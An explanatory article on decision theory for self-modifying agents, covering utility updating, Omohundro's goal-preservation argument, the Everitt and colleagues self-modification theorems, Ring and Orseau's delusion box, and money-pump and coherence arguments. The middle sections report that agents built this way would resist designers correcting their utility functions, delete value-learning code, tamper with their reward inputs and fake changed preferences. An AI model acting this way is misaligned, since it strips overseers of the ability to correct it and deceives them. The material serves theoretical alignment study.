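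This seems reasonable only if behaviour is a good guide to what mattered in the old model. Suppose the machine discovers instead that sales depend only on the weather, and that all three kinds of fruit sell half the time. If sales are the only behaviour it compares, every kind maps to the same equal mixture and is worth 5. The machine becomes indifferent between firm and mouldy fruit, although it never valued fruit for its sales. Learning a fact about sales has changed what the machine values for its own sake, so independent updating fails. A different mapping rule might have kept the preference for firm fruit, but Bayes' rule provides no basis for choosing between mappings.

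### Valuing events without complete worlds

Abram Demski argued in 2020 that the trouble comes partly from defining utility on complete worlds. On the view he criticised, an agent can compute its utility from a full description of the universe in terms of its most basic physics. The agent would then need to revise its utility function whenever it learned better physics, even if it cared only about people or paperclips. Demski preferred to assign desirabilities directly to events, as Jeffrey and Bolker did. He argued that agents can always add another detail to a world they imagine, so they may have no complete worlds to evaluate.

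He also thought it was too strict to require a computable utility function. Suppose an agent values a history at 1 if someone eventually presses a certain button and at 0 if nobody ever does. However many days pass without a press, the value could still be either. But the agent can evaluate the events it observes. For example, it might give a 0.2 chance to nobody ever pressing the button, a 0.4 chance to a first press on day one, and half the previous day's chance to a first press on each later day. The desirability of two days without a press is the chance that someone presses the button later, which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. After four days without a press, it is 0.05 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.2.

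One objection raised on the forum where Demski published the argument was that some probability distributions make even these desirabilities impossible to compute. Suppose a random computer program is chosen at the start, and if it halts at step n, someone presses the button on day n. The agent can compute the probability of a press on any particular day, but no program can compute the probability that the button will ever be pressed. Another objection was that such preferences may leave an agent with no best policy. If the agent also gains a little by delaying the press, it can always do better by waiting one more day, but waiting forever is the worst thing it can do. Demski replied that an agent could aim to limit its losses instead of finding the best policy, and that he didn't want to exclude preferences that people might actually have.

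Another objection was that utility functions never needed to refer to basic physics. A designer can define utility on people or paperclips and let the agent learn a more detailed model of how they behave. This answers Demski when the old concepts remain usable, as "person" does after we learn about atoms. But he doubted that human values always fit one set of concepts, since people switch between different ways of describing the world and have to work out how the values in each relate.

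Critics also asked how an agent with Demski's preferred structure should change its desirabilities as it learns. In Jeffrey's theory, when the agent learns ordinary evidence E, its desirability for A becomes what its desirability for "A and E" was before. Learning E therefore does not change the desirability of an event that entails E, except possibly by moving the zero point. Lewis used this invariance, and it gives independent updating a meaning even for an agent without complete worlds.

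New concepts are harder to accommodate. Suppose the agent gives sound fruit a desirability of 10, then learns to tell sweet fruit from sour and thinks sound fruit is equally likely to be either. It could value both kinds at 10, or sweet fruit at 14 and sour fruit at 6, or the reverse. Jeffrey's theory requires only that the average stay at 10, so the agent needs another rule, such as de Blanc's, to decide how much to value each kind.

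## Formal models of agents that can rewrite themselves

The agents described so far changed what they wanted, if at all, by rules that their designers had chosen. An agent that can edit its own program could decide for itself whether to change its preferences. Omohundro argued that it would almost always decide not to, because it would judge every option by its present utility function, including the option of replacing that function. A successor with different utilities would usually achieve less of what the agent wants now. He compared the agent to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine, who can see that she might be blissful as an addict and still judge, by her present values, that it would be a terrible life. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists anyone who tries to make it value checkers too, because it would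 then play less chess.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what its successor will do and scores the results by its current utilities. Formal models show what happens when either assumption fails.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result, indefinitely. One part of each action affects the world, as a trip to a field does. The other part selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on, and an agent that selects its current one leaves itself unchanged. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a policy takes the agent's whole history into account. The score-keeping machine, for example, follows one policy throughout, even though it adjusts its scores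 after every trip.

The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility of each later step by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1. Let uₜ be the agent's utility function now, h the history after its next action and observation, V the value of everything after that, and E the average over possible observations according to the agent's present beliefs. The agent could then value an action in three ways:

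- *Hedonistic*: E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h)], where V also scores each later step by the utility function the agent will have by then.
- *Ignorant*: E[uₜ(h) + γV(h)], where V uses the present utility function and assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions.
- *Realistic*: E[uₜ(h) + γV(h)], where V uses the present utility function but assumes that the policy the agent has just selected will choose the next action.

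The fruit-gathering machine illustrates the difference. Suppose it has not yet seen any tracks, so it gives the northern trees a 0.3 chance of bearing fruit. Before setting out, it can leave itself alone, overwrite that probability with 1, or overwrite its utilities so that every basket is worth 10, even an empty one. The last rewrite would make it indifferent between the fields, so it would pick one at random, which is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 by its present beliefs and utilities.

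| Rewrite | Trip that follows | Realistic score | Ignorant score | Score the successor will report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | South | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Certain that the north is bearing | North | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Every basket worth 10 | Random | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |

The realistic machine does not change its program. The ignorant machine is indifferent, because it assumes that it will go south whether or not it changes its program. A machine that trusted its successor's report would prefer either rewrite to its current program. Such a machine goes further than the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, who did not model changes of belief. Their agent adopts the successor's utilities but keeps its present beliefs, so it would gain from valuing every basket at 10 but not from becoming certain of the north.

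"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by giving itself a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Each step is worth at most 1, so a plan is worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this rewrite reaches that limit whatever the agent does in the world. An ignorant agent values an action the same whichever rewrite comes with it, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy adopts only successors that also act optimally by its original utility function.

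The proof of the last theorem proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally by the original utilities, and some possible successor would act worse after a particular observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this successor has a lower expected value than one that always acts optimally, so the current policy will not select it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a successor might still have bad plans for situations it will never reach.

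For example, suppose a chess program receives a reward for winning and submits its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic program types the command, but a realistic one does not, because its successor would have no reason to win. However, a realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a wrong utility function. It may even delete code that makes it explore, since by its present estimates exploring usually looks worse than the move it already thinks is best.

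### Rewriting only on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* has a similar test built in. It can rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concluded, in a passage that Hibbard quotes, that the machine can change its utility function only if it proves the change "useful according to the present utility function." The fruit-gathering machine could prove in one line that becoming certain of the north would lower its expected utility from 4 to 3.

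A Gödel machine forgoes even a real improvement if it cannot prove that the change would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty in 2013. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor if all it knows is that the successor will do the same.

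Hibbard proved a similar result for an agent that chooses an action and its next policy together at every step. A strictly better policy would have to be strictly better after some observation, but the agent's current policy already makes the best available choice after every observation, so the agent never has a reason to switch. He assumed that the agent changes only for a strict gain, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that one of the optimal policies leaves itself unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents. In their own theorem, which also covers ties, a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, whichever optimal policy it starts with.

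Omohundro's argument for preserving preferences depends on the assumption about discounting. Suppose a machine gives full weight to fruit it gets today, a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow's fruit and a weight of 0.4 to fruit the day after. It can have a basket worth 4 tomorrow or a basket worth 6 the day after. Today, these score 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the machine prefers to wait. But tomorrow they will score 4 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, and it will take the smaller basket. By its present preferences, the machine would do better to rewrite its discounting today, so the argument gives an agent no reason to preserve preferences that will shift anyway.

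### Tampering with the input

An agent can also leave its utility function alone and corrupt the information that goes into it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to show it anything. They considered four agents:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent values the rewards it observes, so it programs the box to show the highest reward.
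- A *goal-seeking* agent has a goal defined by what it observes, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent values correct predictions, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict.
- A *knowledge-seeking* agent values observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It does not use the box consistently, because the box hides the world from it.

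Ring and Orseau offered arguments for these results rather than full proofs. They calculated that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that expected 0.4 would use the box at any probability above 0.625.

They note that a Gödel machine would also have this problem. If its utility is the reward it observes, it can prove that using the box would increase that utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has the same limit. It shows that a realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but not that it won't tamper with the chessboard program that sends its rewards. Hibbard's remedy, described earlier, was to define utility on the agent's model of the world.

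Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to alter the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can already get the highest reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its program. In a simple case with one possible replacement program, they argued that this agent's best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact.

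In a companion paper from 2011, the same researchers let the agent choose its next program and let the environment read that program. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a choice such an agent might face, in which it can get a higher reward than any other action would bring only by turning itself into a program that can do nothing but a default action. Suppose an orchard owner promises the fruit-gathering machine a full basket every day if it erases its program and stands still. If he keeps his word, the machine gets 10 a day instead of 4, and if he is lying it gets nothing. It should accept if it gives his promise a probability above 0.4. Judging by its present utilities, the machine should then destroy its utility function, because the function was only a means of getting fruit.

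### Why the agent treats its two parts differently

The realistic machine will raise its probability of fruit to 0.5625 if it sees animal tracks, although it refuses to overwrite that probability with 1. Suppose tracks appear 90% of the time when the northern trees have fruit and 30% of the time when they do not. The machine then has a 0.48 chance of seeing tracks, in which case it will go north and expect 5.625. Otherwise it will go south and get 4. Looking for tracks first therefore has an expected utility of 0.48 × 5.625 + 0.52 × 4 = 4.78, compared with 4 for going south at once. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that conditions on it.

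Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* (1984) describes this deference to one's later beliefs. It says that your present probability for a proposition A, on the supposition that you will later give it a probability of r, should be r. In symbols, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r. It follows that your present probability should equal the expected value of your later probability. The machine satisfies this when it looks for tracks. It expects its probability of fruit to become 0.5625 if it sees them and about 0.058 if it does not, and 0.48 × 0.5625 + 0.52 × 0.058 is about 0.3.

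The principle cannot hold for every change of belief. David Christensen gave the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not conclude that she will be able to fly. Likewise, the machine should not defer to a successor that will assign probability 1 to the trees bearing whether or not they are. It has a reason to defer only when it expects the successor to have more evidence and to use it properly.

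Desires have no matching principle. If the machine deferred to whatever utilities it might later have, it would have to accept the rewrite that makes every basket worth 10. A successor that has looked for tracks knows more about the trees, which helps it fill the baskets the machine wants now, but a successor that values empty baskets knows nothing more than the machine does.

Hibbard explains the asymmetry by whether the agent looks forward or back. It can judge a new utility function by predicting what would follow. But it can't use its current model of the world to show that another model would predict better, because it expects the future to fit the current one. Instead, it improves its predictions by looking back at past observations.

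A value learner complicates this picture because it can be wrong about what to want. As in the earlier example, it can expect to do better by its present utilities if it first asks its owner what he wants, so it has a reason to keep learning.

The result changes if the designer implements learning by replacing the utility function. Suppose the machine now values only quantity, so that the northern basket is worth 10 and the southern one 4, but its program will substitute the ripeness values if the owner throws unripe fruit away. The substitution would send the machine south, a loss of 6 by its present utilities, so a realistic machine would delete the code responsible. Everitt and colleagues warn more generally that a value-learning agent will defer to later evidence about what to want only if its present utility function already makes that evidence relevant.

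### Compiling beliefs and utilities into a policy

A realistic agent judges its successor only by its behaviour. Suppose the fruit-gathering machine replaces its probabilities and utilities with a table that sends it north if there are tracks and south if not. The table scores the same 4.78 as the original program, so the machine loses nothing by switching. If the table also runs faster and speed brings in more fruit, the machine has a reason to switch. Everitt and colleagues chose not to penalise self-modification as such, partly because a rewrite might save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same.

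Omohundro had described this kind of compilation in his Stanford talk. A program can store the answers it needs most often, and at the extreme it becomes one lookup table that needs a huge amount of space but very little time. He was discussing ordinary computations such as sorting a list, but choosing an action is also a computation. Whether a table would be worth the space depends on the resources each form of storage requires, which these models leave out.

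The table may even have a row for the case where someone tries to change its entries, with an instruction to stop them. The original machine would have worked out that action from its utilities, and the table only needs to contain it. So the theorems support Omohundro's prediction that agents will act to preserve their goals, but not his prediction that they will store those goals as explicit utility functions.

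The theorems give better support to independent updating. One example is the machine with a line of code that adds 0.2 to the probability of any outcome it values above 8. If it could compare its present program with one that lacked this line, using the original, unbiased probability of 0.3, it would expect 4 without the line and 3 with it. But if it has already run the line and holds a probability of 0.5, it expects 5 from going north and sees no gain in removing the line. The models don't explain how an agent that starts with biased beliefs would discover the bias.

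More generally, the agents in these models begin with beliefs and a utility function, so the theorems cannot show that other designs would become such agents. Everitt and colleagues also point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one described earlier that rewards the machine for doing whatever it does. In that sense, the score-keeping machine could adopt an explicit utility function that assigns value to going north itself and none to baskets, and its behavior would not improve.

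### Choosing a whole policy in advance

An agent could also work out its entire policy at the start and never revise its probabilities. The machine faces four possible worlds: the trees are bearing and there are tracks (probability 0.27), bearing with no tracks (0.03), bare with tracks (0.21), or bare with no tracks (0.49). The policy of going north only if there are tracks is worth 0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × 4 + 0.21 × 0 + 0.49 × 4 = 4.78, the same as before. But the machine never uses its probability of fruit after seeing tracks in this calculation.

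Probability and utility enter this calculation only as a product, as they did for the two weather machines. But this kind of agent uses the probabilities once and afterwards only needs to look up what to do, so it doesn't even have a separate set of beliefs that changes over time.

In the example so far, planning in advance leads to the same actions as conditioning. The two can differ when someone else responds to the agent's policy, as in Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* (2009). Suppose a neighbour who can read the machine's program tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the machine for a half basket. If it lands tails, he gives the machine a full basket, but only if its program would have handed over the half basket on heads. If the values of baskets add together, a policy of handing over the half basket is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and a policy of refusing is worth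 0.

Once the machine has seen heads and conditioned on it, however, handing over the half basket loses it 4 and gains it nothing. An ordinary expected utility machine that knew about the game beforehand would therefore rewrite itself to hand over the half basket. Its successor would do so as if tails still had half the weight, even though it knows the coin landed heads. This is a serious exception to the claim that self-improving agents will keep revising their beliefs by conditioning and acting on the result. The models of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues exclude this case because their environments cannot respond to the agent's program.

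Wei Dai proposed a decision theory in 2009 in which agents always choose this way. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that looks best by its original probabilities, and uses evidence only to determine which part of the policy to carry out. That same year, he suggested several interpretations of those probabilities. In one, all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability measures how much the agent cares about it. The machine then pays on heads because it also cares about what happens in the tails world. Under this interpretation, an agent's probabilities are as much a part of its preferences as its utilities are.

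Wei Dai noted that it seems arbitrary which worlds an agent cares about, though this may matter less if agents are allowed to have arbitrary values. Treating probabilities as degrees of concern also makes some disagreements hard to understand. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, we can check their forecasts against the weather over many days, and one of them will do better. If the numbers only expressed how much each forecaster cared about rainy worlds, neither would be mistaken. A real agent also could not work out its whole policy at the start. It has to calculate as it goes, and its conclusions, such as whether a route is the shortest, are true or false regardless of what it cares about. So even an updateless agent would need something like beliefs while it was thinking.

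### When others can see what the agent wants

Someone who can read the agent's utilities may respond to those too, so an agent may gain by wanting something else. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argued in the early 1990s that it can be rational to change one's preferences for this reason. In Broome's prisoners' dilemma (5 each if both act nice, 1 each if both act nasty, and 7 to 0 in favour of a lone nasty player), two machines that want only their own payoffs will both act nasty. Suppose each instead rewrites itself to subtract 3 from the value of acting nasty to a partner who acts nice. Exploiting a nice partner is then worth only 4, less than the 5 for acting nice in return. If each machine can see the other's utilities and expects it to act nice, both will get 5, which is better by their old preferences as well as their new ones. (They could still get stuck acting nasty, since neither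 wants to be the only one who acts nice.)

David Gauthier argued in 1986 that people could adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, without changing their preferences. But when the time comes, they would still prefer to cheat. Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally in such cases. MacIntosh holds that the later act is not irrational, because by then the agent prefers it.

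Economists reached a similar result with models that go back to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. In these models, people choose according to their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. When people can see one another's preferences, a taste for something other than material payoffs can spread because of how others respond to it, but it loses this advantage when preferences are hidden. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that with hidden preferences, the population must end up playing an equilibrium of the game defined by material payoffs, which in the dilemma above means that everyone acts nasty.

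Visibility matters because a machine does better by pretending to change than by changing if nobody can detect the fakes. Suppose that 20% of the machines that appear to have reformed are fakes. A genuine reformer that cooperates with every machine that appears reformed gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 on average, while a fake gets 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this reasoning to AI systems. They start from three exceptions that Omohundro allowed: an agent may have preferences about the form of its own utility function, storing the function may take too many resources, or the agent may want to make its threats credible.

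The storage exception can mix belief into the utility function. In one example, an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds a proof, it could save memory by deleting the half of its utility function that no longer applies, though it doesn't need to. The remaining utility function would then depend on something the agent has learned. If the proof turned out to be wrong, the agent could correct its belief but could not recover what it had wanted in the other case.

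Most of the paper concerns the third exception. The paper argues that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old one better, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe what it wants. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for helping it. Once she has helped, it no longer has a reason to give her the reward, and if she foresees this she won't help. The AI could solve the problem by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to breaking its word. In another example, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. If it makes itself hate green paperclips, its enemies may make them to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

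A series of such changes can leave an agent with values it would never have chosen at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To win each other's trust, both change their utilities to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips by their new utilities. The first AI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, although it approved of both changes when it made them. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was bad by its original utilities, but its partner would then have had less reason to trust it.

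The paper also predicts that in an environment so competitive that being slightly less effective than one's neighbours is fatal, AIs might give up almost all their original goals in order to influence one another. It stresses that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility, and that AIs might agree to limit the competition. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change.

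Defenders of Omohundro can reply that each of these changes passes his test, since the agent makes it only when its current utilities favour the result. That is true, but it means his argument protects the original goals only one step at a time. They can also reply that the agent often need not change its preferences. Alice cares only whether she will get her reward, and a fixed rule to pay her would reassure her as much as a new aversion to breaking promises. To explain why an agent might need to change its utility function and not just its behaviour, Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot unless the agent's utilities change. But few opponents care about an agent's utilities apart from the conduct they lead to. And if the agent has compiled everything into a policy, its program doesn't determine whether it acquired a new preference or only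 a new rule.

If other agents can inspect its goals, an agent may still have a reason, absent from the other models, to store its preferences separately from its beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs might rewrite their programs to make their goals easier to read, or submit to an inspection program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI that stored its utilities apart from its beliefs could pass such an inspection without revealing what it knew, whereas one that had compiled both into a single table would have to show its partners the whole table or ask them to trust its account of its goals.

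## Models of selection and limited resources

The agents in the formal models already had a probability distribution and a utility function when they began to rewrite themselves. Omohundro made the stronger claim that a self-improving system would acquire both even if it started out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. He argued that an agent whose choices don't fit any probability distribution and utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return, and that a system that examines itself will find and remove such weaknesses.

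### How an incoherent agent loses

Omohundro began with four physical resources that almost every goal requires: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He said an agent has a vulnerability if it can use up these resources without any benefit by its own standards. His simplest case is a man who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The man keeps driving around the bay, wasting time and fuel.

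Anyone who notices such a cycle can profit from it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. She holds A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

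Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose the fruit-gathering machine gives the northern trees a 0.6 chance of bearing fruit and a 0.5 chance of being bare. It will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the trees are bearing, and $5 for one worth $10 if they are bare. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $11 and pays out $10 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses in every case a *Dutch book*.

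A bookie can also exploit an agent that revises its probabilities by some rule other than conditioning. Suppose the machine starts with consistent beliefs, including a 0.48 chance of finding animal tracks. Conditioning on tracks would raise its probability of fruit to 0.5625, but the machine likes full baskets and adds another 0.2, which takes it to 0.7625. A bookie who knows this can arrange three bets:

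1. Before anyone looks for tracks, the machine sells him a ticket for $5.625 that pays $10 if the trees are bearing. They cancel the sale if there are no tracks.
2. The machine bets on the tracks themselves, winning $1.04 if there are any and losing $0.96 if there are none. This is a fair bet at a probability of 0.48.
3. If tracks appear, the machine buys the ticket back at its new valuation of $7.625.

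If there are tracks, the machine loses $2 on the ticket and wins $1.04, for a net loss of $0.96. If there are none, it also loses $0.96. This gives an agent a reason to avoid wishful thinking, but only if someone knows about the bias in advance and the agent doesn't plan around it.

Omohundro's argument also covers how an agent values gambles, and Smith (2008) retells this part in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*. Suppose a machine would pay $10 for a full basket and nothing for an empty one, but pays $6 for a fair coin toss between them. A bookie can sell it the toss for $6, then buy back whichever basket it wins for $10 or nothing, making $1 a round on average. Smith admires the argument because it needs hardly any axioms, but it assumes that the machine values money in proportion to its amount. It is also weaker than a Dutch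 book, because the bookie can lose any single round.

### Which faults get repaired

Omohundro remembered a bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car and attacked it for hours every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such cars, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring. Natural selection removes only the faults that harm animals in situations they meet. Omohundro thought this was why people behave irrationally mostly in situations that were rare during human evolution. A self-improving system, however, could look for faults and repair them before anyone exploited them.

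Smith's biological examples suggest that animals may keep a fault even when others regularly exploit it. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. One species of vampire bat walks up to hens somewhat as a chick would and feeds on the warm skin they offer it. A likely reason these faults persist is that fixing them would also put the animals at a disadvantage. A male wasp that inspected every female closely might lose real mates to less careful rivals.

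Companies can also have cyclic preferences. Three directors who vote by majority can prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each director ranks the plans consistently. Boards still vote by majority in competitive industries, presumably because rivals rarely get the chance to exploit such cycles and voting has other advantages. Most real exploitation doesn't rely on cycles. Fraud, for example, relies on false beliefs, which even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can hold.

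In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) argues more cautiously that competition may, over time, select for agents that we can model well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. This allows for agents that are coherent where it matters and incoherent elsewhere.

### Can an agent avoid losses without being coherent?

The argument also has a logical gap because the classic money pump works only on strict cycles, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose a machine can't detect a difference of one gram. It is indifferent between a basket and one a gram lighter, and between that basket and one a further gram lighter, but it prefers the first to the third. Its preferences are not transitive, yet it need not accept either of the swaps that lead from the heaviest basket to the lightest. Gustafsson tried to cover such cases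 by replacing the options with lotteries and assuming a further principle for comparing them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more general objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none shows this. Those of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern derive expected utility from axioms, without reference to losses. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences.

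Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which he says ignores two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, continuity and completeness. Continuity rules out refusing every gamble that carries any risk of a bad outcome, however small. Completeness requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them.

Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. She will still pick something if she has to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one way people might do this, by first ruling out every option that is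 worse than another and then choosing among the rest by a secondary criterion or by chance.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both, then the egg alone for the album. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she has lost a dollar. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this rule defeats every money pump for completeness and never makes an agent act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

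Gustafsson offers a money pump in defence of completeness, and he uses completeness in his arguments for the other axioms. If Thornley's rule works, those arguments don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

### Replies to Thornley

One commenter replied with a proof that if an agent sets a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can lead it around a loop at a net cost, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because the agent prices every switch. The commenter thought that English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions, and that the more important question was why an AI would have goals in the first place.

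Other critics argue that an agent that follows such a rule will behave as though its preferences were complete. *Why Not Subagents* claims that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximising some utility function. Thornley replied that this argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent rejects any trade that leaves it worse off by one of its several utility functions. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalises a different rule and gives conditions under which an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss. A reader of Petersen's post objected in a comment that such an agent merely picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete.

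The reader's objection holds for a single run of choices. Once the woman has taken the album, one utility function fits all her later choices, and it ranks the album at least as high as the egg plus a dollar. But she might just as well have kept the egg, and a different function would then have fit. An observer could therefore describe her later choices with a utility function that played no part in producing them.

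Gaps in an agent's preferences also make it harder to separate belief from desire. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, explain that theorists represent an agent with gaps by a set of expected utilities, which may rank some options differently. Dividing this set into probabilities and utilities requires further axioms that rule out state-dependent utility, so the problem of the two weather machines remains even for an agent with no vulnerabilities.

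### Many ways to become coherent

Suppose the academic with the three contracts decides to remove the cycle from her preferences. If she drops her preference for C over A, her ranking becomes A, B, C. If she drops A over B, it becomes B, C, A, and if she drops B over C, it becomes C, A, B. All three rankings would protect her from the dean, but each would lead her to a different job.

Her present preferences don't favour any of the repairs over the others. A successor with the ranking A, B, C would pay to move from C to A, which she now regards as a change for the worse. Omohundro's argument that an agent judges its successors by its present utility function doesn't help her, because she doesn't have one yet. She might not think she wasted the $60, since every swap gave her a contract she preferred to the last. The money-pump argument therefore gives her a reason to stop trading in a circle,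 but no reason to choose one ranking over another.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that we can predict little about what an agent will do from its coherence alone. For instance, a man who keeps driving around the bay is not exploitable if he enjoys the drive.

### When thinking is expensive

Omohundro qualified his claim in a 2012 book chapter. He estimated that the number of computational steps needed to find the best action by brute force grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. For an agent with 10 possible sensations and 4 possible actions, looking 10 steps ahead would take about 10¹⁷ computational steps. Levine likewise calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical theory.

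Omohundro therefore asked what machine a fully rational designer would build if the machine had to run on limited resources. The designer has a utility function U and a probability distribution P. Each candidate is a simple machine with an internal state, a rule for changing that state after each sensation, and a rule for choosing an action in each state. Among the machines within the resource limits, the designer picks the one whose actions have the highest expected utility according to U and P. Omohundro called the result a *rationally shaped system*.

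The best machine depends on how much computation the designer can afford and on how complicated the environment is:

- With almost no computation, the machine always does the same thing. This is optimal if, for example, it lives on a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, since it can always go left.
- With slightly more, it responds directly to what it senses. A machine on a grid with a reward at the centre needs to know only which side of the centre it is on.
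- With more again, it learns a few facts that the designer didn't know, such as which of two levers pays better.
- Only with considerably more does it build models of its environment and reason about them. Systems that can model and redesign themselves come later still, and the full expected utility calculation comes last.

The first two kinds of machine, like the lookup table, contain neither a probability nor a utility, although their designer used both. Each increment of computation usually helps less than the one before, so the designer stops adding more when the next increment would not be worth the resources it uses. Omohundro used this to explain why insects survive alongside mammals. A small brain may be the better use of resources in a simple enough niche.

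The same reasoning applies to a self-improving system that designs its own parts. Some of those parts may work best as fixed responses, even if the part that designs them keeps beliefs and preferences separate.

### Counting the entries

Separate storage saves space only when a system has enough possible goals. For a rough estimate of how many, suppose the system can be in 100 situations, with four possible moves in each. A table of the best moves for one goal has 100 entries. If the system may have to pursue any of 100 goals, each of which is to reach a particular situation, the table needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A world model that records where each move leads from each situation takes 400 entries, and a list of the goals adds 100, for a total of 500. Each new goal adds 100 entries to the table but only 1 to the list. With a single goal, however, the table needs 100 entries, while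 the model and list need 401. The model and list take less space only when there are at least five goals.

The model also takes more time to use. If the system plans by checking every sequence of five moves, it examines 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, whereas the table needs one lookup. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro noted that choosing how long to think is itself an economic decision, and that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. A system that expects to pursue the same goal thousands of times could plan once for each situation and store the answers.

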